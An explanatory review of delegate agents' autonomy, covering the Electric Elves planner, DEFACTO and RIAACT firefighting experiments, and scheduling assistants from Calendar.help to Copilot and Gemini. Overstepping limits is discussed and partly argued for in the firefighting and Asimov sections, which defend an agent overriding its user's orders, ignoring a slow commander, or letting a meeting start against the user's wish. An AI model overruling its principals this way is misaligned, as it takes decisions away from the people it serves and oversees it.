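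The planner first avoided whatever the user had forbidden, then met as many of her requirements as it could, and only then compared expected rewards. In one example, if Friday had already told a user's colleagues something about her attendance, she forbade it to do anything five minutes before the meeting except ask her. In the states that such a constraint covers, β is effectively zero, because Friday would have to ask her no matter how many people were waiting.

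The users' ten constraints removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the version the researchers tested. The average number of actions available per state fell from about 3.3 to 2.5, and planning took 28% less time. But even with all ten constraints, a very large number of strategies remained possible, and no single user was able or willing to enter that many constraints, so most decisions still depended on the prices.

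### Changing the prices

Scerri and colleagues varied the planner's prices one at a time and counted the states in which Friday would ask, postpone or make an announcement under each resulting plan. These counts don't show how often Friday would take each action in a working day, because users spent far more time in some states than in others.

As the penalty for colleagues' waiting rose, Friday asked in more states at first, and then in fewer. The later decline occurred because waiting for a slow reply did too much harm. The initial rise is more surprising. When the penalty is low, a wrong guess about the user's arrival does little harm, because it mainly makes people wait, so Friday might as well decide alone. As the penalty rises, wrong guesses do more harm, and the user's better information becomes worth asking for. The 20-unit gap in the meeting room hides this effect because it falls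 entirely on the user and doesn't change with β. A delegate whose mistakes mostly hurt the user's colleagues may need to ask more often when their time counts for more.

Friday likewise needed the user's help most when the penalty for rescheduling was moderate. When the penalty was low, Friday could simply postpone, and when it was very high, Friday could rule that out. As the penalty rose, Friday also announced more often that the user would not attend, which spared the others a delay but gave her less time to arrive. When replies took longer, Friday asked in fewer states, and the number fell fairly suddenly at a point that depended on the penalty for contacting the user.

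Scerri and colleagues also compared the planner's choices with the expected utilities from the formulas, for cases where the user stayed in one place. They considered a small meeting in which the user takes an active part and a large one in which she mostly listens:

| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
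| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large, in her office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

Open-ended asking does very badly in every row. The huge negative numbers come from the exponential wait cost, and no real meeting could waste that much time, but the ranking would hold even if the cost accelerated much more slowly. HA does best or nearly best in every row. For a large meeting with the user away, it does no better than acting at once, because she is so unlikely to answer before the wait cost becomes too high.

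Apart from the initial postponements, the planner always chose the strategy with the highest value, or one tied for it. This shows that the researchers implemented their model correctly, but not that the prices were right, since both calculations rest on the same group's estimates. In four of the six cases, the planner delayed the meeting twice before asking the user anything. These delays gave Friday time to become more certain, but the user's colleagues bore the first inconvenience.

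A separate test used random configurations of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, each with a randomly set decision quality and constant reply rate. One agent could always answer at once but made the worst decisions. In 70% of the configurations, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When wait costs grew slowly, the agent usually did best to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When they grew fast, it gave that party a brief chance to reply and then took over. The longest and most varied strategies appeared when wait costs grew at a moderate rate, though these strategies usually had fewer than eight actions.

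The 70% figure depends on the exponential wait costs that every configuration used. If wait costs had risen steadily and without a deadline, constant reply rates would have given the agent no reason to take back control. The result is still useful for teams whose losses accelerate, because it shows that the need for several steps was not unique to one office in California.

Scerri and colleagues also compared their model with an experiment by Michael Goodrich and colleagues, who had measured how well robots performed under four control systems as a human operator neglected them for longer. Robots that could do more for themselves lost less performance. When Scerri and colleagues treated neglect as a slow reply, their model produced curves of roughly the same shape. They chose the values for decision quality themselves, so the match is a plausibility check rather than a precise prediction.

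### One question at a time

All these calculations concern a single decision. Scerri and colleagues recognised that users answer each question more slowly when they have many to answer, and that Friday did not account for this. They also noted that agents could save effort by predicting one another's actions. If a second late participant's agent is about to postpone the meeting, Friday does not need to interrupt its own user.

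Wang and colleagues have since put a price on competition between questions. Take two tasks that are both stuck until the same person answers, with delay costs of w₁ and w₂ per period, and suppose that she is available in any period with probability a. She should answer the more expensive one first. The other then waits an extra 1/a periods on average, so sharing her attention costs

min(w₁, w₂) / a

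If the six colleagues together lose 6 units a period, another agent's question costs 1 unit a period, and the user is available half the time, the other agent's question waits two extra periods. The price is therefore 2 units. With more than two tasks, Wang and colleagues add up the prices for all the pairs. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy based on this sum cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible policy and 18% to 31% less than three common rules for deciding when to ask. These results assume that the system already knows what each delay costs.

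### Who sets the prices

The developers of the Electric Elves set the weights at 2 for rescheduling, 1 for colleagues' waiting and 0.25 for the value of the meeting without the user. (Each weight multiplies a function with its own scale, so the 1 for waiting does not mean that β was 1.) Scerri and colleagues defended these settings by showing that small changes to them made little difference to Friday's behaviour. This is reassuring about small errors, but the plan could still be wrong if the colleagues would have chosen a weight of 5 for waiting. The researchers did not measure how much anyone lost by waiting a minute.

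The alternative is to let each user set the weights, but she gains from a low β while other people bear the delay. The group's first prototype, which used decision trees, also left the matter to each user, though it had no weights. Scerri and colleagues considered it an advantage that this part of the system could ignore the team, because that made it simpler to build. With the planner, the developers at least had to write down a number for colleagues' time, which the colleagues could then dispute.

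Delegates based on language models usually have no such number. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in one respect, and recorded whether the model acted or held back. The models acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user had not asked for the action. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference for most models; the changes ranged from a fall of 16.7 points to a rise of 1.7. This is weak evidence about waiting, because being seen by others is different from making them wait, and the scenarios for each feature came from only three families. Still, it gives no reason to expect a model to take other people into account unprompted.

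A developer also can't safely infer how much weight to give teammates' waiting time from a model's opinions. Every model that Pochampally tested stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. For one, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. But three of the models followed explicit rules with balanced accuracy of at least 97.3%, which favours stating that weight in a delegate's instructions.

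Even with agreed prices, the model assumes that the team has a single utility to maximise. When the user is at her desk and three colleagues are waiting, asking her means that she gains 20 units and they lose 15 in total. The net gain is 5, so at β = 1 the delegate asks. If she is late every week for fifty weeks, she gains 1,000 units and each colleague loses 250. The delegate still makes the same choice each week, because the model doesn't account for who lost out in earlier weeks. Setting β above 4/3 would stop the delegate from asking, but it would also do so for a user who was late only once.

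Adding everyone's gains and burdens together was easier to justify in Tambe's group, where the burdens may have evened out over time and the group shared in the user's gain if her presence made the meeting better. A customer or job applicant kept waiting by someone else's delegate has no such share, and delegates whose principals want different things need a different calculation.

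## Disaster-response teams: when following the human slows everyone

Everyone on a firefighting team wants the fire out, so the team can add up its gains and losses without arguing over whose time matters more. If following a slow human is ever a mistake, that should be easiest to show here. Members of Tambe's group tested this in the mid-2000s with DEFACTO, a disaster-response program in which one person acts as incident commander and directs a team of simulated fire engines.

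*The Future of Disaster Response* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) describes a simulation in which a software agent controlled each fire engine. The agents could decide among themselves which engine went to which fire, or they could pass the choice to a human commander, who assigned engines on a map. Several buildings were on fire at the start, and the flames spread to neighbouring buildings unless the engines contained them quickly. In a real city, the harm from a slow decision would therefore fall on the people next door.

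### Four, six and ten engines

The researchers compared four strategies. In the first, the agents kept every decision. In the second, they sent every decision straight to the person. In the third, each agent tried to handle a task itself and passed it to the person if it couldn't do so immediately. In the fourth, the whole team of agents tried first, and the person got only the tasks the team had failed to allocate. Unlike Friday's time limit, none of the four took a decision back from a person who was slow to make it.

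Three volunteers each did 27 runs of 15 minutes. They tested three team sizes (four, six and ten engines) under each of the three strategies that involved a person, and repeated each combination three times. Including two hours of practice, each volunteer spent about nine hours on the experiment. The fires always started in the same places, and the score was the number of buildings saved.

With four engines, the agents alone saved 50 buildings, and the strategies that involved a person did better. With ten engines, for two of the three volunteers, the agents alone did better than every strategy that involved a person. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had concluded that human involvement always benefited the team.

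Oddly, for two volunteers, both of the mixed human-agent strategies saved fewer buildings with six engines than with four, although the scores recovered at ten. The agents alone did better with every increase in team size.

The experiment was small, with three people and three runs per combination, and Schurr and colleagues report no test of statistical significance. The volunteers could also learn where the fires would start, which should have favoured the strategies they tried last. The experiment is still good evidence that a human can make a team of agents perform worse, because this happened with more than one person and more than one strategy, but it does not reliably show the team size at which this begins.

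### Late starts and idle engines

The experiment counted buildings and not seconds, so it can't show how much of the damage came from waiting for the human. The researchers' mathematical model does separate the possible causes. In each time step, every working engine completes one task, and the team loses one unit for every task still unfinished. Let N be the number of engines, D the number of tasks and q the quality of an agent's decision. At step t, the agents alone earn

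N · q − (D − N · t)

A person makes better decisions, of quality qₕ, but only starts at step tₕ and can keep only K engines busy, where K is less than N and has a ceiling set by human attention. From step tₕ onwards, the person's team earns

K · qₕ − (D − K · (t − tₕ))

In each step before that, it simply loses D units.

Suppose there are 60 tasks and six time steps. An agent's decision is worth 10 and a person's is worth 25, but the person starts in the second step. They can direct three engines out of four, or four out of ten. The totals are then:

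| Team | Agents alone | Person directs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 engines | −36 | 45 |
| 10 engines | 450 | 180 |

With ten engines, the person falls 270 units behind. Starting in the first step would have earned them 300 units, so the late start accounts for 120 of the shortfall. The other 150 are lost because six engines stand idle while the person directs four. In this example, a person who started sooner would still do worse than the agents, and letting the agents direct the neglected engines would close more of the gap.

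The model doesn't explain the poor results with six engines, because in it an extra engine never makes a person's team worse. Schurr and colleagues left the question open. Perhaps the volunteers and the agents were following different plans, so too few engines went to each fire.

The researchers suggest choosing a strategy by first having the person command a small team alone, say four engines, and comparing the result with what the agents achieve. This would give a fair idea of the person's judgement but little idea of how many engines they can handle, because a commander who is excellent with four may be unable to manage ten.

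The volunteers also had to work from a flat map, because the researchers had switched off DEFACTO's three-dimensional view of the city for these runs so that skill at navigating it would not affect the scores. In a separate test, 20 people took an average of 17.1 seconds to find a building in the three-dimensional view and 29.3 seconds on the flat map. After seeing the three-dimensional view, 90% of them reassigned engines, though nobody checked whether the new assignments were better. Still, some of the harm the volunteers did may have come from the map, and a designer should try a better display before removing the human.

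### Harm ranked above obedience

A fire engine's agent that expects a human order to result in lost buildings can obey or refuse. *Asimovian Multiagents* (Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues, 2007) draws on the first two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to address this choice. Under the first, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Under the second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The researchers wanted guarantees about how mixed teams of people and agents would behave, because such teams had failed in unexpected ways.

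The idea of building this ranking into software was already more than ten years old. In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) had asked how a program could define harm and avoid it without an impossible amount of computation, and when it should stop a person from harming herself.

Friday's planner ranked the user's fixed rules above her colleagues' waiting. Asimov's ranking is nearly the opposite, since harm to the colleagues would override any instruction from the user. That ranking wouldn't protect people in a meeting room from delay if lost time never counts as harm. But if even a wasted minute counts, the agent would have to override its user whenever someone is waiting, because Asimov's law also forbids harm "through inaction".

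Schurr and colleagues identify this vagueness as one of three difficulties. Another is that Asimov wrote about one robot and one human, whereas an order to a team may affect many of each. The third, and their main concern, is uncertainty, since neither the agents nor the humans have perfect information. They argue that an agent must detect when it is uncertain and overcome that uncertainty while still obeying the laws.

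In a fire, this uncertainty affects both an engine's agent, which knows its own street, and the commander, who sees the whole city but may not know that a particular road is blocked. An order to leave a burning house looks harmful to the agent but may be right if a hospital is about to catch fire. The agent would lose the benefit of the commander's wider view by refusing every order it disagreed with, but if it always obeyed, it would drive into a blocked road when told to.

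The agent can also object and listen to the reply. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* describes a robot that checks, among other things, whether the speaker has the authority to give an order and whether the action is known to be dangerous. If it refuses, it explains why, so that the person can supply whatever was missing. That works well when there is no hurry, but a fire keeps spreading while the agent and the commander talk.

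### Time to question an order

In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) worked out when such a conversation is worth the time. The name stands for Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time. The planner behind Friday treated the user's answer as always right. In RIAACT, an inconsistency arises when the agents judge that a human's decision would seriously hurt the team, or when the human disagrees with a decision by the agents.

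The model has seven kinds of state. Two record who has control before a decision is made, four record who made the decision and whether the other side agrees with it, and the last is the finished task. The four actions are to transfer control, decide, resolve a disagreement, or carry out the decision as it stands. Every action takes an uncertain amount of time, and the team earns nothing if it finishes after the deadline.

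The main trade-off fits in one line. Let L be the value of carrying out the disputed decision, G its value once the two sides have resolved their disagreement, and r the probability that they finish in time. Ignoring the short time needed to carry out a decision, resolving is worthwhile if

r > L / G

In the paper's example, a decision by the agents that the human disputes saves 5 buildings. A decision they all agree on saves 6, but none if it comes after the deadline. Resolving the disagreement is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of finishing in time is above 5/6, or about 83%. If resolving it takes 9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5, the team needs about 14 seconds. The full model, which includes the time to carry out the decision, gives 14.8 seconds. With less time left, the team should go ahead with the disputed decision.

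(For decisions by the human, the paper gives 6 buildings if the agents agree and 7.5 if they don't. These two numbers are presumably the wrong way round, since otherwise the team would lose buildings by resolving the disagreement.)

RIAACT also takes control back from a slow human, which the DEFACTO strategies had not done. In the same example, the human should try to decide as long as more than 3.6 seconds remain. After that, the human should hand the decision to the agents, which are faster but make worse decisions on average.

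Seconds matter here, so the researchers changed how the planner handles time. Friday's planner divided time into fixed steps. Coarse steps could miss the last moment when an objection was worthwhile, and fine steps would make planning too slow. RIAACT instead calculates how the value of every action in each state changes as the deadline approaches. When one agent detects an inconsistency, the whole team commits to a single attempt to resolve it, so the commander doesn't get the same objection from six engines.

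Schurr and colleagues tested RIAACT in DEFACTO with six fire engines and a simulated commander. When the commander's order conflicted with the agents' view, 8.7 seconds remained before the fires would spread out of control. Averaged over 50 runs, RIAACT saved more buildings than always accepting the order or always rejecting it, at all five of the speeds they tried for resolving a disagreement.

The advantage shrank as resolving became slower. If resolving takes 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the two sides almost always finish within 8.7 seconds. If it takes 12 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2, they do so only about 5% of the time. The advantage in that case was small but still statistically significant. Its source is unclear, because with so little chance of success the planner should usually just carry out the order, as the always-accept rule does.

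Simulating the commander let the researchers run the test many times, but the simulation lacked much of what makes a real commander hard to question. For example, a person who has heard five mistaken objections may ignore the sixth. The researchers also assumed that half of the inconsistencies would be useful to raise. If only one in ten were, most of the agents' objections would delay good orders.

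A more basic problem with using this method in meetings is that the user may be unavailable. RIAACT's commander can discuss an order within seconds, but a late user may take an hour to answer a message. A delegate that can't get a reply to its question won't get one to an objection either.

### Whose goal the agents serve

Suppose ten engines ignore a slow commander and save more buildings than they would have by waiting, which is what the commander wanted. If the commander saw both scores, they would probably want the engines to do the same next time.

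The meeting room has no score that everyone accepts. The late user might tell her delegate not to let the meeting start without her, while her six colleagues would rather begin. She may have all the facts right and care more about being there than about their twenty minutes. If the delegate lets them start anyway, it shifts the loss from them to her, using a β she did not choose, rather than correcting a mistake. Seeing the result afterwards wouldn't change her mind, because she would have lost what she asked the delegate to protect.

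Sometimes her instruction does rest on a mistake. If she wrongly believes the meeting starts at eleven, ordering the delegate to keep everyone waiting will probably not get her there in time. The delegate should question the order, as RIAACT's agents would, and she will probably be grateful. Her colleagues benefit too, but what she wants is enough to justify the objection.

A private delegate should follow a rule against serious harm even when its user objects. A good argument for this rule is that the user's colleagues matter whatever the user wants, and Asimov's first law protects every human being, not just the robot's own team. But the argument depends on how bad the harm is, and the firefighting experiments don't show how many minutes of delay in a meeting would amount to harm. They also provide no evidence for or against the argument, because they never involved a conflict between one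 person's interests and another's.

Later research on human-agent teams mostly can't fill that gap, because it usually assumes a shared goal. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants, chosen from about 6,000 search results, and included only those in which the people and agents were working towards a shared goal. If agents in such a study do better by acting without approval, we still learn little about what a delegate owes to a stranger.

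A delegate that overruled its user for other people's benefit might not help them for long. If a user expected her delegate to use her location against her, she would have good reason to turn off location tracking, which let Tambe's delegate, Friday, postpone a meeting without asking him. Her colleagues would then wait longer for an answer.

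## Calendar.help: the organiser saves time and the invitee does the work

Calendar.help was an email scheduling assistant that Cranshaw and colleagues began to build at Microsoft Research in February 2015. Many of its users were recruiters. Unlike the members of a firefighting team, a recruiter and the person she writes to may not share a goal. She may want an interview much more than he does, and he hasn't agreed to anything when her delegate's first message arrives.

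Suppose a recruiter wants to talk to a candidate next week. She emails him as usual and copies in the assistant, called Cal. Cal checks her online calendar and her standing preferences, such as how long her meetings last, and emails the candidate a "ballot", a short list of times when she is free. He checks his own calendar and replies with a time that suits him. Cal then puts the meeting in her calendar and sends him an invitation that he can add to his. If none of the times suits him, Cal proposes others, and if he doesn't reply, it sends a reminder.

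When a meeting has several invitees, Cal writes to each of them separately. This spares them from reading each other's messages, but they also can't see what the others have answered. People who reply early must keep their chosen times free until the last person replies, or risk a clash. Cranshaw and colleagues concede that a shared poll may work better for large groups, because people sometimes find they can move another commitment once they see which times suit everyone else.

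### Software, workers and experts

Calendar.help split each request into small jobs, such as finding the length of the meeting or deciding whether a new message belonged to an existing request. Software did the jobs it could do with enough confidence, and the rest went to paid workers, who saw only the information needed for each job. A worker could press a button marked "I can't answer", which sent the whole request to an expert, who read all the correspondence and decided what to do next. In the studies, the same people did the small jobs and the expert work, from separate queues.

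The researchers had good reason to keep people involved. A program they trained on past replies to ballots identified exactly the right set of times in only 73% of test cases. A delegate that relied on it alone would have booked some meetings at times the invitees had not chosen. Simple rules for finding the requested time in the organiser's first email did worse, at 39%.

### Five months in a large company

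The best evidence comes from the researchers' last field study, which ran from April to August 2016 in a technology company with about 100,000 employees. They offered no payment and set no quota, whereas in two early studies they had given each organiser $100 and required at least five meetings a week. In the last study, 178 organisers made 1,894 requests involving 1,981 different invitees, and Cal booked 1,626 meetings. Cranshaw and colleagues give the success rate as 82%, but 1,626 out of 1,894 is 86%.

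The researchers took the organisers' continued use of Cal as a sign that it was useful. This is convincing for the ten heaviest users, who scheduled 1,016 of the meetings, but 83 of the 178 organisers made only one request.

Experts had to step in on 61% of requests, often because of something an invitee did or failed to do. Of these escalations, 32% involved several replies from one person or a reply that didn't fit the ballot, 27% happened because no proposed time suited everyone, and 26% because Cal had waited too long for an answer. (An escalation could have more than one cause.) An automatic reminder brought in an estimated 15% to 22% more replies. If that failed, an expert tried to get an answer, but 14% of all requests never received one.

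Cranshaw and colleagues also explain the requests that came to nothing in another way. They write that organisers cancelled all 268, typically because they were only testing the service or were recruiters who had approached someone who might not have wanted a new job. Since 268 is 14% of 1,894, these are probably much the same requests. In the recruiting cases, the candidate ignored Cal and the recruiter eventually gave up. The candidate may well have meant his silence as a refusal, in which case Cal was reminding him to answer a request he had already declined.

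### Minutes saved and minutes spent

The evidence that organisers saved time is self-reported. One user estimated saving three to five minutes per meeting, and probably two to three hours a week. These figures are hard to reconcile, because even at five minutes each, saving two hours would take 24 meetings, and the busiest organiser in the last field study averaged 13 a week. Other users were glad that Cal did the chasing, which some considered the worst part of scheduling.

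Paid workers spent much longer on each request than that user saved. The average request took about 13 minutes of work. Requests that never reached an expert averaged 2.6 minutes, and the others averaged 19.3. This can still make sense, as it does when an executive employs a secretary. But unless the user's estimate was far too low, Calendar.help mostly moved the scheduling work to other people.

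Invitees also had to compare Cal's list with their own calendars and, as Cranshaw and colleagues acknowledge, "still had to handle the burden of manually responding". The researchers don't estimate how long this took.

Invitees would have had to do some of this work anyway, because they would have had to answer the recruiter's own emails. Cal offered only times when the organiser was free, which may have saved the invitee a round of messages. But Cal reliably sent reminders, and organisers may request more meetings when each request takes only one line. The researchers would have had to measure how long invitees spent on scheduling with and without Cal to find out whether it saved them time overall.

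Song, Ashktorab and Malone (2025), in *Togedule*, measured the effects of a scheduling tool on invitees and organisers separately. The tool uses a language model to adjust the list of possible times as people respond, and they compared it with a shared calendar and with written messages much like email. In an experiment with 48 attendees, people had a significantly lower mental load with the tool than with either alternative. In another with 18 organisers, people made faster and better decisions with the tool. In the first prototype, however, the first person to respond had to look through the full set of times, while later people usually saw a shorter list shaped by the earlier answers. These later people had less to do but also less influence, unless they asked to see more options.

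Cal's invitees also had little chance of benefiting in return. An organiser made about eleven requests on average, while most of the nearly 2,000 invitees probably heard from Cal only once or twice. Cal therefore mostly lacked the reciprocity that led Jonathan Grudin to treat ordinary e-mail as an exception.

### A pushy assistant

One job candidate complained to a recruiter that Cal was a little too pushy. The recruiter joked about it and passed the complaint on to the researchers, who limited Cal's reminders to business hours. They heard about the problem only because the candidate was willing to complain. Someone who badly needs the job is more likely to keep quiet, so the lack of other reported complaints is weak evidence that invitees were content.

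Organisers typically avoided using Cal with people senior to them. They may have thought it rude to make a superior deal with an assistant, which would mean they recognised the burden and left it to people with less power over them. Or they may have worried about appearances, because having an assistant suggests that one is important. For that reason, one organiser who wanted to meet his peers at other companies as equals sometimes called Cal his "colleague". Whatever the motive, if organisers decide whom Cal may contact, senior people are the most likely to escape its reminders.

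Invitees also gave up some privacy. Many took Cal for a real person, and they could not know how many workers might read their replies. The workers signed non-disclosure agreements. Cranshaw and colleagues note that no participant expressed a concern about privacy, but the participants were the organisers, who had signed up for the service.

### Cancel unless the organiser objects

To reduce the chasing, Cranshaw and colleagues designed a default for invitees who don't reply. Cal would send a second automatic reminder, which they expected to bring in another 5% to 7% of responses. If the invitee ignored that too, Cal would warn the organiser and then cancel the request unless she chose to keep it. They had not deployed this default when they wrote the paper, so they could not report how often organisers would have chosen to keep a request.

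The default resembles the time-out that led one of the Electric Elves to cancel its whole group's research meeting. Cancelling does much less harm here, though, because the meeting has no fixed time and the organiser can start again with one email. Cal would also have better grounds for acting than Friday had after five minutes, because two unanswered reminders suggest that the invitee isn't interested, while a late user's silence was little evidence of whether she was coming.

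An expert could instead keep trying. In the field study, experts spent about 16 minutes on each request that reached them. If one in ten of the remaining invitees agreed to meet, each meeting gained would take about 160 minutes of expert work. The other nine would get more messages about a meeting they had shown no interest in.

The researchers presented the default mainly as a way to save their workers effort, but it would also help invitees. Invitees would stop getting reminders without having to decline, and anyone who had already replied could stop keeping times free. It is less clear what Cal should do when five invitees have replied and a sixth has not. Cancelling would waste the five replies, while booking the meeting would suit everyone except perhaps the sixth. Cranshaw and colleagues don't discuss this case, which matters less for Calendar.help because 84% of its requests were for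 two-person meetings.

The organiser keeps a veto, and the researchers mention no limit on it. She can decide in a moment to keep the request, and the invitee may then go on receiving messages. A designer could let her extend a request once and then require her to send a new email in her own name, so that each further attempt would take her a little work.

A wrong cancellation could also hurt the invitee more than the organiser. A candidate who has been ill for a week may come back to find that the interview is no longer on offer. As described, Cal warns only the organiser, and a recruiter with other candidates may not bother to object. Cal could remove most of this risk by sending the candidate a final email explaining that the request has lapsed and that a reply would reopen it.

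### Scheduler, x.ai and Clara

In late 2016, Microsoft offered a preview of Calendar.help to people on a waiting list, with its digital assistant Cortana replacing Cal. Cortana followed up with anyone who had not replied within 48 hours. In June 2021, the company launched the service as Scheduler, an add-on to its Microsoft 365 office software that cost $10 a month for each organiser.

Valdez (2021) reported in *Scheduler, a new Microsoft 365 service, makes scheduling meetings easier and faster* that Cortana now completed most requests automatically and that human staff helped with the rest. At a price of $10, software had to do most of the work. The experts in the first Calendar.help study earned $15 an hour or more, so $10 would buy at most 40 minutes of their time, enough for about three requests at the 2016 average. Valdez also put the average time to schedule a meeting at 6 to 29 minutes,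 but did not separate the organiser's time from the invitees'.

Scheduler could see when people in the organiser's company were free, so it could often book meetings with them without asking. This saved colleagues work, but gave them less chance to explain that an empty hour in their calendar was not really free. People outside the company still had to answer emails.

Scheduler seems to have treated silent invitees differently from the planned default. According to Tony Redmond's *Delegate Meeting Coordination to Cortana* in Practical 365, Cortana told the organiser that nobody had responded and asked what to do next. The organiser could drop the meeting or try another week, which restarted the process. This gave her full control, but Redmond describes no automatic cancellation, so if she ignored the question, people who had already replied might be left with no decision.

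Microsoft retired Scheduler on 1 September 2023 without giving a reason. The technology news site Petri thought low usage was probably a major factor. *Microsoft to Close Cortana Scheduler Service* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2022) similarly suggests that too few customers found the service worth its fee. That fee reflected what organisers would pay to save their own time. An invitee who disliked Cortana's emails could affect the product's success only by complaining to an organiser or refusing to answer.

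A rival assistant, x.ai (unrelated to Elon Musk's later company, xAI), had already closed. Bizzabo, which makes event-management software, bought the company in May 2021, and the service ended on 31 October. In *Scheduling Tool Will Be Sunset* (2021), x.ai's founder called the business healthy and explained that Bizzabo wanted the technology for its own platform. destinationCRM's *Bizzabo Acquires x.ai* (2021) reports that the technology would help people at the same event arrange meetings with each other. The closure is therefore poor evidence that customers had lost interest in scheduling assistants.

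Clara, another rival, is still on sale. When Forbes (2017) profiled it, Clara was part software and part human, cost $99 to $399 a month and answered emails within 15 minutes, even at night. Business associates of its chief executive had sent Clara flowers or chocolates about a dozen times in two years, so at least some invitees were pleased. Clara now works without human staff. Clara Labs promises in *Stop scheduling. Just CC Clara* that no human at Clara reads the emails. It also advertises an 80% cut in the time spent on scheduling, but gives no figure for the time invitees spend.

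Clara's standard plan costs $80 a month for 30 meetings, or $2.67 each. If Clara saves its user three to five minutes per meeting, as the Calendar.help user estimated for Cal, the plan pays for itself once the user's time is worth between $32 and $53 an hour. A lawyer's or recruiter's time could easily be worth that much, so either could justify the plan without considering anyone else's time.

Clara Labs' *Clara closes the loop, from start to finish* promises that Clara will stay in the email thread until a meeting is confirmed, but the company's help page, *Follow-Ups*, describes a limit. The user chooses how many times Clara will write to someone who doesn't respond and how many business days it waits between messages. Clara notifies the user when it reaches the limit. The count restarts whenever the invitee replies, unless the reply explicitly asks Clara to stop following up. Invitees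 can therefore stop the reminders themselves, but they have to write an email to do it.

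## Office assistants since 2025: drafting, asking and moving meetings

Clara and Calendar.help were separate services that an organiser had to copy into an email. Microsoft and Google now build assistants into Outlook and Gmail which can read and change the user's mail and calendar. As of late 2026, both companies' assistants normally ask before they send an email they have written. Outlook's assistant can answer invitations and move some meetings without asking, once the user has allowed it.

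### Moving and declining meetings

Outlook's automatic rescheduling covers the user's own appointments and her meetings with one other person. She switches it on for an event and can list the days and times she would accept instead. If she later accepts or schedules something else for the same time, Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, moves the first event to the nearest available time within those limits. The other person gets an ordinary update. Microsoft acknowledges that he will not know Copilot moved the meeting, and is considering how to improve this.

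Copilot moves the meeting without asking the user or the other person, so nobody waits for an answer. But only the user has chosen the acceptable times. If the other person declines the new time, Copilot stops managing the meeting because it can't tell whether he wants a different time or no meeting at all. The two of them then have to sort it out themselves. Microsoft plans to let Copilot accept times he proposes, which would give him more influence.

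Copilot also stops after moving a meeting five times, while the Electric Elves' limit was three postponements. Microsoft's reason is that a meeting moved so often is "probably not a priority". It may not be one for the user, but it may matter a great deal to a new employee who has been trying to see his manager for a month.

Outlook users can also give Copilot standing instructions. Microsoft's *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot* gives examples such as accepting every invitation from a manager if the calendar is free, and declining any meeting that conflicts with an existing one. The user approves the instruction once and Copilot applies it from then on. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the worldwide release of automatic replies was due to run from late January to early March 2026. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced an activity history that explains each action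 to the user. Microsoft did not mention any explanation for organisers whose invitations Copilot had declined.

An immediate refusal can still help the organiser, who might otherwise have waited three days for it. But under a blanket rule Copilot doesn't compare the two meetings, so it might decline an urgent one to protect a routine catch-up that the user would gladly have moved.

The user's settings also decide which of two other people has to adjust. Suppose she is due to meet a junior colleague at ten, and her manager invites her to something else at the same time. If she has told Copilot to decline conflicts, the manager must find another time. If she accepts the invitation and has switched on rescheduling for the first meeting, the junior colleague bears a displacement cost, the burden of moving something already in his calendar. Neither setting takes into account how hard it would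 be for him to move.

### Asking before sending

Microsoft is more cautious with Copilot Cowork, which carries out longer tasks across its office software. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, Cowork shows the user a preview before it sends an email, posts a message or schedules a meeting. She can approve the action once or choose "Don't ask again", which skips the question for similar actions in the same conversation. That means fewer interruptions, but if she chooses it when approving a harmless note to one colleague, Cowork might send a more awkward note to another without showing her first.

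Gemini, Google's assistant, works in much the same way in Gmail and Google's other office programs. Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026) describes a preview card that lets the user edit and confirm an email or meeting before anything happens.

Gmail's "Help me schedule" feature suggests meeting times, and Google extended it from two people to groups in March, according to *Use Help me schedule in Gmail to easily set up a meeting* (2026). Gemini proposes four meeting times by default, and the user sends them in an email. A guest who picks one can book it for everybody, according to Google's *Suggest times to meet with Gemini in Gmail*. Unlike with Calendar.help, guests who reply early don't have to keep several times free, but the first to choose may set the time for up to 19 others. Gmail warns of conflicts it can find, but a guest whose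 calendar it can't access may still be invited at a time when he is busy.

Google's more independent agent, Gemini Spark, can reply to invitations, move or cancel events, and answer email. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Spark is designed to ask before it sends communications or modifies the user's data. But it can also run scheduled tasks while the user is offline, and Google warns that the user may then be unable to stop an unintended action.

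| Assistant | What it can do without asking each time | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook automatic rescheduling | Move her own appointments and two-person meetings | Switching it on and choosing acceptable times |
| Outlook calendar instructions | Accept, decline or follow meetings; remove cancelled ones | Approving each rule once |
| Copilot Cowork | Repeat similar actions after "Don't ask again" | Approving emails, posts and meetings |
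| Gemini in Gmail | Draft emails and suggest times | Sending emails and confirming meetings |
| Gemini Spark | Run some scheduled tasks | Approving communications and changes to her data |

When an assistant stops for approval, the person expecting the email waits too. Cowork marks such a task "Needs user input", a label shown to the user but not to her correspondent. Google may add something similar to Gmail. Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, found the labels "Needs your input" and "Ready for review" in the app's code for an unreleased feature. Neither label would tell a correspondent when to expect an answer.

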